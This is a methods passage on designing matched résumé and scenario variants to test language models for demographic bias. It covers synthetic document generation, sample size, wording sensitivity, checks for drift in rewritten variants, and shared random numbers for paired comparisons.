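Real résumés include details that a scaffold's author might not think of. But they may also contain clues about the person, such as a school or a career break, even after the name is deleted. Public résumés may also be in the models' training data, which is one reason Castleman and colleagues made new ones.

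A language model can quickly write hundreds of documents, but they may all turn out alike. To avoid this, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) used a template-and-fields generator for the 697 scenarios in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*. The scenarios cover six domains: hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each one compares two people with identical qualifications and states their race, sex and other attributes outright. For each domain, the researchers wrote a template with a type of situation, a list of qualification fields, a decision to make and the possible outcomes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled it in. They also gave the model different settings to build on, such as a scholarship decision or a grade appeal in education, to keep the scenarios from repeating.

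Bhargava and colleagues then checked how similar the scenarios were using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts have similar lists. Cosine similarity, a standard measure, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. They left out the demographic labels and compared every pair of scenarios within each domain. The average similarity ranged from 0.37 in hiring to 0.56 in criminal justice, which they take as evidence that the model had not written the same scenario repeatedly.

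The same numbers served as a check on whether the scenarios' content depended on the group. If the model had written different kinds of scenario for, say, Black women and Indigenous men, scenarios about the same group would have been more alike than scenarios about different groups. That pattern did not appear. Average similarity within groups and across groups never differed by more than 0.027, and in education, where the difference was largest, scenarios about the same group were slightly *less* alike.

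This is reassuring about the broad subject matter, but an average over whole documents could easily miss a telling phrase. Such phrases could appear because the generator's instructions included both candidates' demographics. One hiring scenario, with a white and a Black candidate, is set at a pharmacy in a "diverse urban neighborhood". We don't know whether the model would have written that for two other candidates. Both candidates share the setting, so it gives neither an obvious advantage, but it could make race more prominent in that scenario than in others. Castleman and colleagues take the safer approach of leaving demographics out of the instructions for the base résumé and adding them later.

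The source of the text can affect the size of a result. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested programs that rank résumés against a job posting. A model wrote 525 of the résumés, covering 22 professions, using real ones as examples. Another 1,175 came from a public collection. On average, changing the sex that a name signaled pushed 32% of the top-ranked synthetic résumés out of the top group, compared with 25% of those from the public collection. The overall patterns were similar, but because the size of the effect differed, a tester with enough resources should run both kinds.

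### Why twelve documents are a sample of twelve

A tester with a budget of 480 calls could write 12 résumés and submit each under 40 names, 20 white and 20 Black. This takes much less work than writing 240 résumés and submitting each under two names, but the tester also learns much less from it.

The reason is that a name may matter more on some résumés than on others. Suppose the true gap varies from résumé to résumé with a standard deviation of $\sigma_D$, and repeated runs of the same text vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the tester uses $n$ résumés with $k$ pairs of names each, and the individual names within a group all have the same effect, the standard error of the average gap is

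$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_D^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{nk}}$$

Adding names reduces only the second term. Only more résumés reduce the first. With $\sigma_D = 4$ points and $\sigma = 3$:

| Design | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 résumés, 40 names each | 480 | 1.19 |
| 12 résumés, unlimited names | Unlimited | 1.15 |
| 240 résumés, 2 names each | 480 | 0.38 |

Even an unlimited supply of names barely helps the first design. One unusual résumé among the 12, with a gap of −12 points, would move the average by a point. (The earlier standard error of 0.3 for the payroll test assumed that the name shifts every score equally. With $\sigma_D = 4$ it would be 0.4.) The design would be fine if the tester cared only about those 12 résumés, because the first term would drop out, but testers nearly always want to learn how the model treats applicants in general.

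Hoffstedde and colleagues made 2,880 calls to each model in each condition, but these used only 60 résumés, which is the sample size for generalizing to others. Their analysis gives each résumé its own baseline score but assumes that sex has the same effect on all of them, so their reported margin of error, about ±0.04 points, may be too small for conclusions about other résumés. Bhargava and colleagues ran each scenario three times and took the majority answer. They note that their statistical power comes from the number of distinct scenarios.

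A small pool of duties limits variety in the same way. With 30 duties and three on each résumé, the average duty appears on 20 of the 200 payroll résumés. If the wording of one duty happens to make the name matter more, it affects about a tenth of the sample.

### The wording that every document shares

All 200 payroll résumés also come from one scaffold, so in that respect they are a sample of one. Early bias tests of language models had an extreme version of this problem. They produced thousands of test items by filling in the blanks in single-sentence templates, such as "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]".

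Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded such templates while keeping roughly the same meaning, then measured bias again with versions of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. In a test of whether the model rated sentences about men as more positive than sentences about women, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the result. In nine of the 13, a statistically significant difference became insignificant, and in three, an insignificant difference became significant. A small change in the numbers can cause either shift. Only one rewording reversed the direction of the difference.

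Their other results are harder to dismiss. In a fill-in-the-blank test with the sentence "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", the model associated 22% of positive traits more with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised this to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. Another test, of whether the model draws unfounded conclusions about a person's sex, used about two million items built from one template. Putting that template into the passive voice changed one measure of the difference between women and men from −0.114 to +0.175. The large number of items did not prevent this because they all shared the same template. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2023), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, reached a consistent conclusion after paraphrasing and resampling two published benchmarks.

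Newer models seem less erratic, but rewording still matters. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes. When the researchers worded the question in three equivalent ways, the answer changed at least once in 10.5% of cases. It also changed in 6.3% of cases when they asked the identical question three times, so more than half of the apparent effect of wording could be ordinary inconsistency.

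In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes in Bangladesh, GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 depending on the wording, but no model's score changed sign. In Bangla, rewording changed the ranking of models, though one of them had run mostly on different software for some wordings. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), where models rate locations on qualities such as intelligence and morality, rewording mainly changed how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused to answer. In one case, reversing the rating scale raised refusals from 10% to 61%. These studies suggest that the direction of a bias is usually more stable than its size, but they mostly changed the question and not a document, so they are only indirect evidence about scaffolds.

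Gan and colleagues also measured how much a tester gains by spreading a fixed number of responses over many templates. They treated the average over 360 templates and 200 statements as the right answer, then estimated it from only 200 responses per model. When all 200 came from one template, the estimate was off by 10.63 percentage points on average. When they came from randomly chosen combinations of template and statement, the error was 1.86 points. Balancing the types of template reduced it only slightly more, to 1.75. Their templates differed a lot, and some included instructions to play a policy maker or take an indignant tone, so varying résumé scaffolds would probably help less, but it takes little extra work. The payroll tester could write five scaffolds, with the sections in different orders and the shared text in different words, and use each for 40 résumés.

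### Strong, borderline and weak candidates

A base document must also leave the model a real decision to make. In one of Bhargava and colleagues' criminal justice scenarios, a judge is sentencing two people for loitering. Both have jobs, good references and no criminal record, and the probation department has recommended the same small fine and 20 hours of community service for each. When the researchers asked what sentences the defendants *should* get in scenarios of this kind, all six models treated the two alike at least 98% of the time. The models may have been impartial, or the scenarios may have been too clear-cut to reveal bias.

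The payroll test can fail in the same way. Suppose the model shortlists anyone who scores 70 or more, and a Black name lowers every applicant's score by two points. The name changes the decision only for applicants who would have scored between 70 and 72 under a white name. If the résumés average 70, with the same standard deviation of 12 as before, about 13 of the 200 fall in that range. If they average 46, one or two do. Both sets would show the two-point gap in scores, but a tester who looked only at shortlisting decisions would probably find nothing in the weaker set, or in a set of outstanding applicants.

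Castleman and colleagues' method lets a tester control how qualified each candidate is. They collected 186 job descriptions from a recruiting website and had a language model list the required and preferred qualifications in each. A model then wrote a base résumé that met exactly the requirements. They removed one, two or three required qualifications to make a weaker version, and added one, two or three preferred ones to make a stronger version. When the candidates differ in qualifications, the tester therefore knows in advance which one is better. Of the 6,809 pairs they built, 2,361 had one better-qualified candidate, and 4,448 had equally qualified candidates who differed in race or sex.

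The first group shows whether a model can recognize merit at all. The models had to pick a candidate or decline to choose, and most of their mistakes were refusals to choose. Each cell gives the share of correct picks for résumés written by Claude Sonnet 4, then for those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44%, 50% | 76%, 88% |
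| GPT-4o-mini | 50%, 59% | 86%, 97% |
| GPT-5 | 83%, 90% | 98%, 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87%, 93% | 99%, 99% |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The results matter for a bias test because a model that can't tell a qualified applicant from a less qualified one may treat Black and white applicants alike simply by failing to distinguish between applicants. Every model in the table did at least as well on the résumés that Gemini wrote, which is a good reason to use more than one generator.

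The right answer is known in advance only if the list of qualifications is right. One added qualification was a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". Seven of eight models declined to choose between an applicant with a computer science degree and one whose résumé listed no education. Castleman and colleagues counted this as an error, though a recruiter might reasonably have judged the second applicant's experience equivalent. The researchers checked a sample of the pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors. The models were right nine percentage points less often, on average, on résumés adapted from real ones posted on Reddit, so the clean synthetic pairs probably make the task look easier than it is.

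The payroll tester can apply the same method to the pool. Résumé 117 is borderline because it meets the four requirements and no more. Removing the line about payroll taxes makes a weak version, and adding a payroll certificate and experience supervising a colleague makes a strong one. A reasonable mix would be 60 weak, 80 borderline and 60 strong résumés. The tester could report the gap for each group as well as overall, since Bertrand and Mullainathan found a larger gap among stronger résumés than among weaker ones.

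What counts as borderline depends on the model, however. The tester should run the base documents without names and see how many the model shortlists. If it rejects or accepts nearly all of them, the tester can add or remove qualifications until the decisions are mixed. The tester must finish these adjustments before adding names, because someone who adjusts the résumés after seeing the gap could end up choosing the ones that produce it.

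## Producing the variants without changing anything else

The payroll tester now has 200 saved résumés, each with empty slots for a name and an affiliation. The tester can add the cue by replacing a string in a slot, inserting a written block, or having a language model rewrite the document.

| Method | What stays identical | What can drift | Cues it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a string | Every character outside the slot | Words that must agree with the cue, such as pronouns | Names, labels |
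| Insert a block | Everything outside the block | The block's length, tone, and implied skills or seniority | Clubs, hobbies, languages |
| Rewrite the document | Nothing for certain | Length, grammar, tone, seniority, skills | Dialect, personal writing style |

### Replacing a string

For résumé 117, a short program copies the file twice and fills the name slot with Greg Baker in one copy and Jamal Jones in the other. Grammar is the main difficulty. The payroll résumés contain no pronouns, but reference letters and patient records contain many. "Her manager promoted her" becomes "his manager promoted him", so a program that always replaces "her" with "his" gets one of the two wrong. Some names are also ordinary words. Replacing the name Grant with Emily throughout a document may turn "wrote grant applications" into "wrote Emily applications". The tester can avoid both mistakes by marking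 a separate slot for each pronoun and name while writing the base document.

The method also works on long documents. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes a study in which Rickman changed only the pronouns and gendered terms in 617 real long-term-care records and had language models summarize both versions. Google's Gemma described cognitive decline and fracture risk objectively in the men's summaries, but in the women's it described the same facts in softer terms, as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Meta's Llama 3 did not show this difference.

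Some languages need more slots than English. In Spanish, an accountant is a *contador* or a *contadora*, so a tester has to check every job title as well. A masculine title left under a woman's name looks like a mistake, and a model might score her lower because of it.

### Inserting a block

Signaling an attribute through a club or hobby means adding a line or more of text. In the earlier example, one person is treasurer of a Black accountants' association and the other is treasurer of a county association, so the office and the implied skill stay the same. Pairing "mentors teenagers at a Black church" with "treasurer of a golf club" would change both, because only the treasurer handles money.

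Both variants need an affiliation block, and the tester should compare them with each other, not with the unedited résumé, which has none. Suppose adding any affiliation changes the score by $h$ points and the racial signal changes it by a further $\tau$. The Black variant's score then differs from the unedited résumé's by $h + \tau$, but from the white variant's by $\tau$ alone.

Results from *FAIRE* (2025), a benchmark for bias in résumé scoring, show how large $h$ can be. It compares unedited résumés with versions that include gender-related experience. GPT-4o-mini scored the male version 0.20 to 0.72 points below the unedited résumé in all ten careers, on scores that averaged a little over 4. The lower score could be a penalty for men or for the added text, and this comparison can't distinguish them. With GPT-4o in finance, the male version lost 0.18 points and the female version lost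 0.14, so most of the loss was common to both and the gap between the sexes was only 0.04.

Adding a name to a document that had none can change its score whatever gender the name suggests, much as inserting a block of text can. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model gave an underqualified applicant a lower score under both men's and women's names than with no name. Another gave a well-qualified applicant a higher score under both. A tester who compared only the women's version with the nameless one would have concluded that the first model was biased against women and the second in their favor, even though men's names moved the scores in the same direction.

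### Letting a model write for each group

Some cues, such as dialect, run through the whole text and can't be inserted into a slot, so Tonneau and colleagues had a language model translate their questions. Using a model for other cues, by asking for one payroll résumé for Emily and another for Greg, risks changing more than the name. Three large studies show what tends to happen when a model writes separately for each group.

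For a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had ChatGPT write more than 34,500 résumés for 54 occupations, using typical men's and women's names, according to Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*. ChatGPT gave the women work histories that made them younger and less experienced. When the researchers asked it to rate the résumés, it gave the highest ratings to older men.

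The résumés show how ChatGPT imagines working women, but they would be useless as matched variants. The women have less experience, which is an ordinary reason for a lower rating, so even a perfectly fair judge would have rated them lower.

The writing and the judging therefore need separate tests. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran one study of how GPT-3.5 scored résumés and another of how it wrote them. *Automating Inequality?*, published in *PNAS* in November 2026, tested the two separately on a larger scale. Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, had registered the plan in advance, which was to tell a model that a job seeker was a woman or a man, or to leave the sex out. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that the main experiment used six models and 98 occupations to produce 35,280 résumés, which works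 out at 60 for each model and occupation.

The wording differed by sex. Even after the researchers removed direct references to sex, a classifier (a program trained to sort texts into groups) identified the intended sex 81% of the time. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, explains that the models gave lower scores to women in occupations where women are the minority and to men where men are the minority, so the average gap was close to zero. In the most segregated occupations, the gap was about 2.7% of the score. Where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

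A tester can separate writing from judging by crossing them. Let $Y(w,a)$ be the average score of a text written for group $w$ and shown under a name from group $a$, with 0 for men and 1 for women. The total gap splits into two parts:

$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = \underbrace{[\,Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)\,]}_{\text{writing}} + \underbrace{[\,Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)\,]}_{\text{judging}}$$

Suppose the payroll tester lets a model write freely for Greg and for Emily, then swaps the names on half the copies. These scores are invented:

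| | Shown under Greg's name | Shown under Emily's name |
|---|---|---|
| Text written for Greg | 74 | 73 |
| Text written for Emily | 70 | 69 |

Emily's own résumé scores five points below Greg's. Four of those points come from the text, and one comes from the name. A tester who scored only the two original résumés would attribute all five to the judging model. (Here the two parts are the same whichever text or name the tester holds fixed. If they weren't, the name would matter more on one text than on the other, and the tester should report both figures.)

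Telling the model that writes the documents to be fair doesn't reliably remove bias. In the *PNAS* study, asking for gender neutrality left much of the bias in place, and Carrasco Farré notes that asking a model to favor women overcorrected, changing scores by more than 20%. Supplying more specific education and experience worked better, but only for some of the differences in the writing. This is a good reason to specify the qualifications in the base document, so that the model has less to invent.

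### When the qualifications are fixed but the words are not

Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, supplied much more detail. They took 30 anonymized profiles of real job seekers from a German job-matching company and combined each with 40 names, split evenly between men's and women's names and between German and Turkish ones. Every applicant was 40 years old, and each man shared a surname with a woman. Several models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote a German résumé for each of the 1,200 combinations. The profiles had no employers or dates, so the researchers told the models to fill in missing information realistically.

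The researchers then tried to remove signs of the applicant's sex. They deleted the personal details, removed names from the rest of the text, and neutralized gendered nouns, so that *Beraterin*, a female consultant, became *Berater*. They trained a classifier to predict sex from what remained. It weighted each word by how often it appeared in a résumé and how rare it was elsewhere, and kept only the few most predictive words. All 40 résumés from a given profile went into the same set, either training or test, so the classifier couldn't succeed by memorizing a person's qualifications.

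The classifier was right 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini and 67.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, an open model, compared with 50% for random guessing. For GPT-4o-mini, it needed only about five words on average. The most useful was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker or specialist, which predicted a woman in all 30 repetitions of the analysis. The researchers merged the masculine and feminine words, *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau*, into a single form, which still predicted a man.

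The neutralizing step erased the difference between *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau*, but not the difference between those two words and *Fachkraft*. Merging all three would have removed that difference too, but it would have left *Profi* ("pro"), which was associated with men in Gemini's résumés, and a tester can't list every such word in advance.

This drift is much subtler than that in the *Nature* study. The résumés did not differ noticeably in length by sex, and counts of assertive and cooperative words showed no consistent pattern. The same drift did not appear for ethnicity, where accuracy was 50.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 52.1% for Gemini. *Fachkraft* and *Fachmann* mean much the same, and Leininger and colleagues say that recovering someone's sex from a résumé is not evidence of discrimination. But if a tester used these résumés as variants, each would contain an unplanned cue as well as the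 name, and any gap in the results could come from either.

### Neutral first, identity second

One response is to have the model write a neutral résumé first and add the identity afterwards. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, built their system this way in August 2026. A language model writes base résumés with no name, age or other personal details, some that match the job and some that don't. In one further call per base résumé, the model produces nine variants, with instructions to keep the skills and experience the same and add only the specified identity. Each résumé then goes through a translation step, and another model extracts its main contents. The system then converts these contents and the job description into embeddings and ranks the candidates by cosine similarity.

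This is better than writing each variant from nothing, because all nine start from the same qualifications. The trial had 100 base candidates and five jobs, and found no failures by the researchers' own thresholds. But they say that the system varies one characteristic at a time, and their list of variants contradicts this:

| Version | Name | Age | Commute | Languages | Disability | Characteristics changed |
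|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | French, man | Young | Close | French | No | – |
| V01 | French, woman | Older | Far | French, English | No | 4 |
| V02 | French, woman | Young | Very far | French, Arabic | Yes | 4 |
| V03 | French, man | Older | Close | French, Arabic | Yes | 3 |
| V04 | North African, woman | Young | Far | French, Arabic | Yes | 4 |
| V05 | North African, man | Older | Very far | French, English | No | 4 |
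| V06 | French, woman | Older | Close | French | Yes | 3 |
| V07 | French, man | Young | Far | French, English | Yes | 3 |
| V08 | North African, woman | Older | Very far | French, Arabic | No | 4 |
| V09 | French, man | Young | Close | French, English | Yes | 2 |

Every variant differs from the baseline on at least two of the five characteristics. If V01 had scored badly, nobody could tell whether the cause was her sex, her age, her commute or her English. English is also a skill, so V01, V05, V07 and V09 have a qualification that the baseline lacks.

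The only comparison in the table that isolates a single characteristic is between V07 and V09, which differ in the length of the commute. Their average similarity scores were 0.0025 and 0.0013 above the baseline, so a longer commute made a difference of 0.0012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The mixture was avoidable. Apart from the baseline's own values, the table contains three kinds of name, one age, two commutes, two sets of languages and one disability status, so the same number of variants, nine, could have changed one value each. The value for North African women would still have changed sex and origin together, a simplification that Yashwant and colleagues acknowledge. If the effects simply add up, the nine existing results are just enough to calculate the nine separate effects, but there are no further results to test whether they do add up.

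Under the instructions, the baseline résumé should have no name or age, but the researchers list it as that of a young man with a French name. If the text has no name, every variant adds one, and part of any difference from the baseline may come from having a name at all.

Yashwant and colleagues proposed a check for unintended changes in qualifications. For variant $v$ of a base résumé, with $s$ as the similarity to the job description, they define drift in qualifications as

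$$\Delta_{\text{qual}}(v) = \bigl|\,s(v) - s(\text{base})\,\bigr|$$

The main measure of bias is the average of $s(v) - s(\text{base})$, which is the same subtraction used in the drift check, but with the sign kept. Suppose the similarity falls by 0.03 when the writing model adds a disability to a résumé. This could happen because the writing model also dropped the line about payroll taxes, or because the ranking system penalizes any mention of disability. Both measures give the same results in either case. If the writing model added a skill worth 0.03 and the ranking system took off 0.03 for the disability, both measures would be zero. The résumé would then pass the drift check despite the added skill, and the bias test despite the penalty for disability.

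All nine variants scored slightly higher than the baseline, by 0.0013 to 0.0074. The largest increase, and the only statistically significant one, was for V06, an older woman with a disability. Unintended differences between the résumés may explain these results more simply than a ranking system that favors her, though such a preference is conceivable. The step that labels each résumé by age counts years of experience as a sign of being older, so "older" may also mean "more experienced". The variants also went through one more round of writing than the baseline, which could have brought them closer to the job description's wording.

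The average candidate also moved between 4.3 and 5.3 places in a ranking of 100, which Yashwant and colleagues attribute to the added identity. Some of that movement could come from rewriting, translating and extracting each résumé separately. They could have measured that movement by having the model rewrite the baseline without adding an identity. Their comparison of the baseline with itself can't measure it, because the text and scores are the same both times.

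They acknowledge that the trial is an illustration based on a single run and that the model might add stereotypes along with the identity, and they recommend that people review a sample of the variants. Having the model write each résumé once, with slots for a program to fill in, would be simpler and would remove most of the problem for names and labels.

### When a model prefers its own writing

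Language models tend to score their own text above text by people or other models, even when the quality is similar. For this reason, Yashwant and colleagues recommend using models from different families to write and to judge. A preference for machine-written text in general would have a similar effect. For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms and found that generic AI-written résumés scored higher than human-written ones, even though the AI versions left out obvious information.

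Whether this distorts a paired test depends on how the tester made the pair. Let $m$ measure how closely a text resembles the judge's own writing, from 0 to 1, and let $p$ be the number of points that a full resemblance adds. If the effects add up, the measured gap is

$$\tau + p\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the values for the two variants. When the two differ only in a name, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are practically equal and the preference cancels, however large $p$ is. The judge could have written all 200 payroll résumés itself without biasing the comparison.

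The judge's preference for its own writing doesn't cancel out if it wrote more of one variant than of the other. Suppose $p$ is 6 points. If the tester keeps a human-written résumé for the white applicant and has the judge rewrite it for the Black applicant, the rewritten version gains up to 6 points, enough to make a real 2-point penalty look like an advantage. Having the judge rewrite both versions helps, but if the rewritten versions have $m$ values of 0.9 and 0.7, a difference of 1.2 points remains. Dialect is especially hard to handle because a cover letter in African American English probably resembles the judge's usual writing less than one in standard English does, even if the judge wrote both.

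The preference can matter even when it cancels out, because if it lifts every résumé close to the maximum score, the name has little room to raise scores further. Using a different model as the writer reduces this risk but doesn't prevent drift, since a writer that gives women less experience will do so whichever model judges the result. Castleman and colleagues used two writers, which is a better precaution. If a gap appears with only one of them, it is probably partly due to that writer.

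### Checking the finished variants

The tester should check the variants before the model under test scores any of them, starting with the easiest and most exact check, a text diff. This program lists every place where two files differ. For the payroll pairs, it should list only the name line. Any other difference, even an extra space, is an error that the tester can fix. With inserted blocks, the diff should list only the blocks. After a full rewrite, it will list almost everything, so the tester should instead extract the facts from each version, such as years of experience, job titles and qualifications, and compare those.

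The next check is to compare word counts, for the whole document and for each section. If the résumés written for women have 20 fewer words under "work experience", something other than sex has changed. Equal counts are much weaker evidence that nothing else has. The German résumés did not differ noticeably in length by sex, and neither did the reference letters in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, but the letters still differed in their use of pronouns and of words describing helpfulness.

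A classifier can look for such differences without a list of suspect words. The tester removes the cues, trains the classifier on some of the pairs, and has it predict which text in each remaining pair belongs to which group. As in the German study, both variants of a base document must stay on the same side of the split. This check is meant for rewritten documents. It is pointless after a simple name swap, because removing the names leaves two identical texts. With 200 pairs, each tested once, chance accuracy is 50% with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a result much above 57% would be unlikely to be due to chance.

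The words the classifier relies on matter as much as its accuracy. If it separates the groups by "assisted" and "led", the writer has changed the applicants' seniority, and the tester should discard the variants. If it relies on two synonyms, the tester can replace both with one word and run the check again. A classifier that counts words will miss differences in word order or emphasis, so low accuracy doesn't prove the texts are equivalent.

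Quality ratings can catch some of the remaining unintended differences between variants. The judge must be neither the model that wrote the variants nor the one under test, and it must not see the cue. In an experiment reported by Fortune (2026), people reviewed the same résumé under the name Emily or James after being told that AI had helped write it. Emily's reviewers were 22% more likely to question whether she could be trusted. If those ratings had been used as a quality check, résumés that differed only in the name would have appeared to differ in quality.

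Removing the name may not blind the judge, since the German and *PNAS* studies show that the text itself can reveal sex. The judge's own bias could then look like a difference in quality, the same problem as in the ManpowerGroup check. Narrow questions such as "Does this applicant have two years of payroll experience?" leave less room for bias than broad ones such as "How strong is this applicant?" The tester can ask both kinds, and should decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable. If the differences in ratings within pairs have a standard deviation of 4 points, 200 pairs give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.6 points, which is narrow enough to rule out a two-point difference in quality but not a half-point one.

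The last check is a placebo edit, which should go through the same production steps as the real one. For a name swap, the tester might change "available from Monday" to "available from Tuesday". For an inserted block, the placebo is another block of the same length, such as a line about hiking in one version and cycling in the other. For a rewrite, the tester has the model rewrite the résumé twice with the same instructions and the same identity, then scores both versions. If two such rewrites of résumé 117 differ by four points, a four-point gap between its Black and white versions is not evidence of bias. These random differences should mostly average out across all 200 résumés, but if the writer tends to give one group less experience, that difference will remain in the average.

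## Fixing random seeds, and what a seed does not fix

Chance can enter the payroll test when a program draws duties from the task pool, when a language model writes part of a document, and when the tested model samples its answer. Testers fix seeds to make these steps repeatable. Giving both variants of a résumé the same random numbers can also make the gap between them easier to measure. Both techniques take some care, and testers may not be able to do either fully when the tested model runs on someone else's servers.

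### How one extra draw changes every task

The same seed always produces the same sequence of random numbers. So a tester might run the résumé program twice with the same seed, once for the white variants and once for the Black ones, and expect both applicants to get the same duties.

Two runs with the same seed will make the same random choices unless one run uses a random number that the other doesn't. Suppose the program picks each Black applicant's association at random from a list of five, but gives every white applicant the same county association. To pick an item, it multiplies the next random number by the length of the list and rounds up.

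| Random number | White variant | Black variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | First duty: no. 13 of 30 | Association: no. 3 of 5 |
| 0.87 | Second duty: no. 27 of 30 | First duty: no. 27 of 30 |
| 0.13 | Third duty: no. 4 of 30 | Second duty: no. 4 of 30 |
| 0.65 | Earlier task: no. 10 of 15 | Third duty: no. 20 of 30 |
| 0.29 | Qualification: no. 3 of 8 | Earlier task: no. 5 of 15 |

Both runs produced the same five numbers but used them for different things. The applicants now differ in one of their duties, in their earlier task, and probably in their qualification. If the program builds all 200 résumés in one run, the shift also carries over into every later résumé. A rule that rejects implausible combinations and draws again can cause the same fault if it rejects a combination in only one of the runs.

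Disease modelers know this problem well. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) explains that most epidemic simulations take all their random numbers from a single sequence, so one additional draw can change everything after it. A vaccine that has only benefits can then appear to make an outbreak worse. *Common Random Numbers*, from the documentation for the simulation tool Vivarium, notes that changing only the order of the draws can also cause this problem.

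In the payroll test, the fault would not favor either group on average, because both groups' duties would still be chosen at random from the same pool. But the test would lose much of the benefit of pairing. In the earlier example, the standard error could rise from 0.3 points to as much as 1.2.

Klein and colleagues solve this by giving each kind of decision its own sequence of random numbers. Their program turns the decision's name into a number and adds it to the seed. Each simulated person also has a fixed place in the sequence. In the payroll program, the first duty on résumé 117 would always use the 117th number in a sequence named "first duty", no matter how many numbers the program used for the associations.

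A simpler solution is to draw the items once, save the text and make both variants from the saved copy, as the payroll tester did with résumé 117. Separate sequences still help if the tester later adds a slot to the scaffold and wants everything else to stay the same.

### Why shared randomness reduces noise

Statisticians call the use of the same random numbers on both sides of a comparison *common random numbers*. Let $X$ be the score under the white name and $Y$ the score under the Black name. The variance of the difference is

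$$\text{Var}(X-Y) = \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(X,Y)$$

Suppose each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the two scores are independent, their covariance is zero and the variance of their difference is 100 + 100 = 200. If their correlation is 0.8, the covariance is 0.8 × 10 × 10 = 80, and the variance of the difference falls to 200 − 160 = 40. With 200 pairs, the standard error of the average gap falls from 1.0 point to 0.45. Independent scores would need five times as many pairs to give the same precision.

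Using the same random numbers for both variants doesn't change the expected gap between their scores, because each variant's scores keep the same distribution. It changes only how the two sets of scores are correlated. Klein and colleagues needed less than a tenth as many simulations for some purposes once the random numbers were properly matched. They also warn that starting both runs from the same seed often achieves little on its own, because the correlation disappears soon after the runs first differ.

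Shared random numbers can even increase the variance. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports an inventory simulation in which they produced a negative correlation. In the example above, a correlation of −0.2 would raise the variance from 200 to 240. *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* notes that the method works well in a broad range of models, but that proofs that it helps cover only a rather limited class of systems. A tester can check whether it helps by calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores.

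### Reusing the noise when a model writes

When the cue is a dialect or a personal style, a model has to write each version, and it picks every token (a word or word fragment) partly by chance. Two cover letters may then differ because of the applicant's identity or because of chance. Using the same random seed for both letters should remove some of the chance differences.

Restarting the seed is not always enough. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a chatbot that has answered, "My favorite color is blue. It is the color of the sea." To find out how the answer would have continued if the model had generated "purple" instead, they feed it the question and the answer as far as "purple", and let it continue. If they restarted the seed there, the random number that originally determined "My" would now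 determine the word after "purple". This is the synchronization fault again, because the new input has a different number of tokens from the original and the draws no longer line up.

Their solution is to store the state of the random-number generator at every token, and to use a sampling method known as the Gumbel-max trick. If $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, the program gives each token its own noise value $g_t$ and chooses the token with the largest total:

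$$\log p_t + g_t, \qquad g_t = -\log(-\log u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the formula for $g_t$ produces Gumbel noise. With fresh noise each time, the method picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, so it doesn't change how the model writes overall. Because the noise is separate from the model's probabilities, a tester can change the prompt and reuse the same noise.

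Take a choice between two tokens, A and B, with stored noise of 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B:

| Probabilities of A and B | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 | A |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.2 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.5 = −0.70 | A |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.69 + 0.2 = −0.49 | −0.69 + 0.5 = −0.19 | B |

With this noise, the model picks A whenever A's probability is above about 57%. If the model originally picked A at 60%, raising A's probability to 70% can't cause a switch to B. More generally, another token can replace the original choice only if its probability has risen relative to the original token's. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability.

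The researchers tested the method on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. The models answered 2,000 questions. The researchers changed one token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half, and the models then rewrote the rest with either the stored noise or new noise. Across the 4,000 rewritten answers, those generated with the stored noise were closer to the originals by edit distance, which is based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. This held for both models and at every setting tried.

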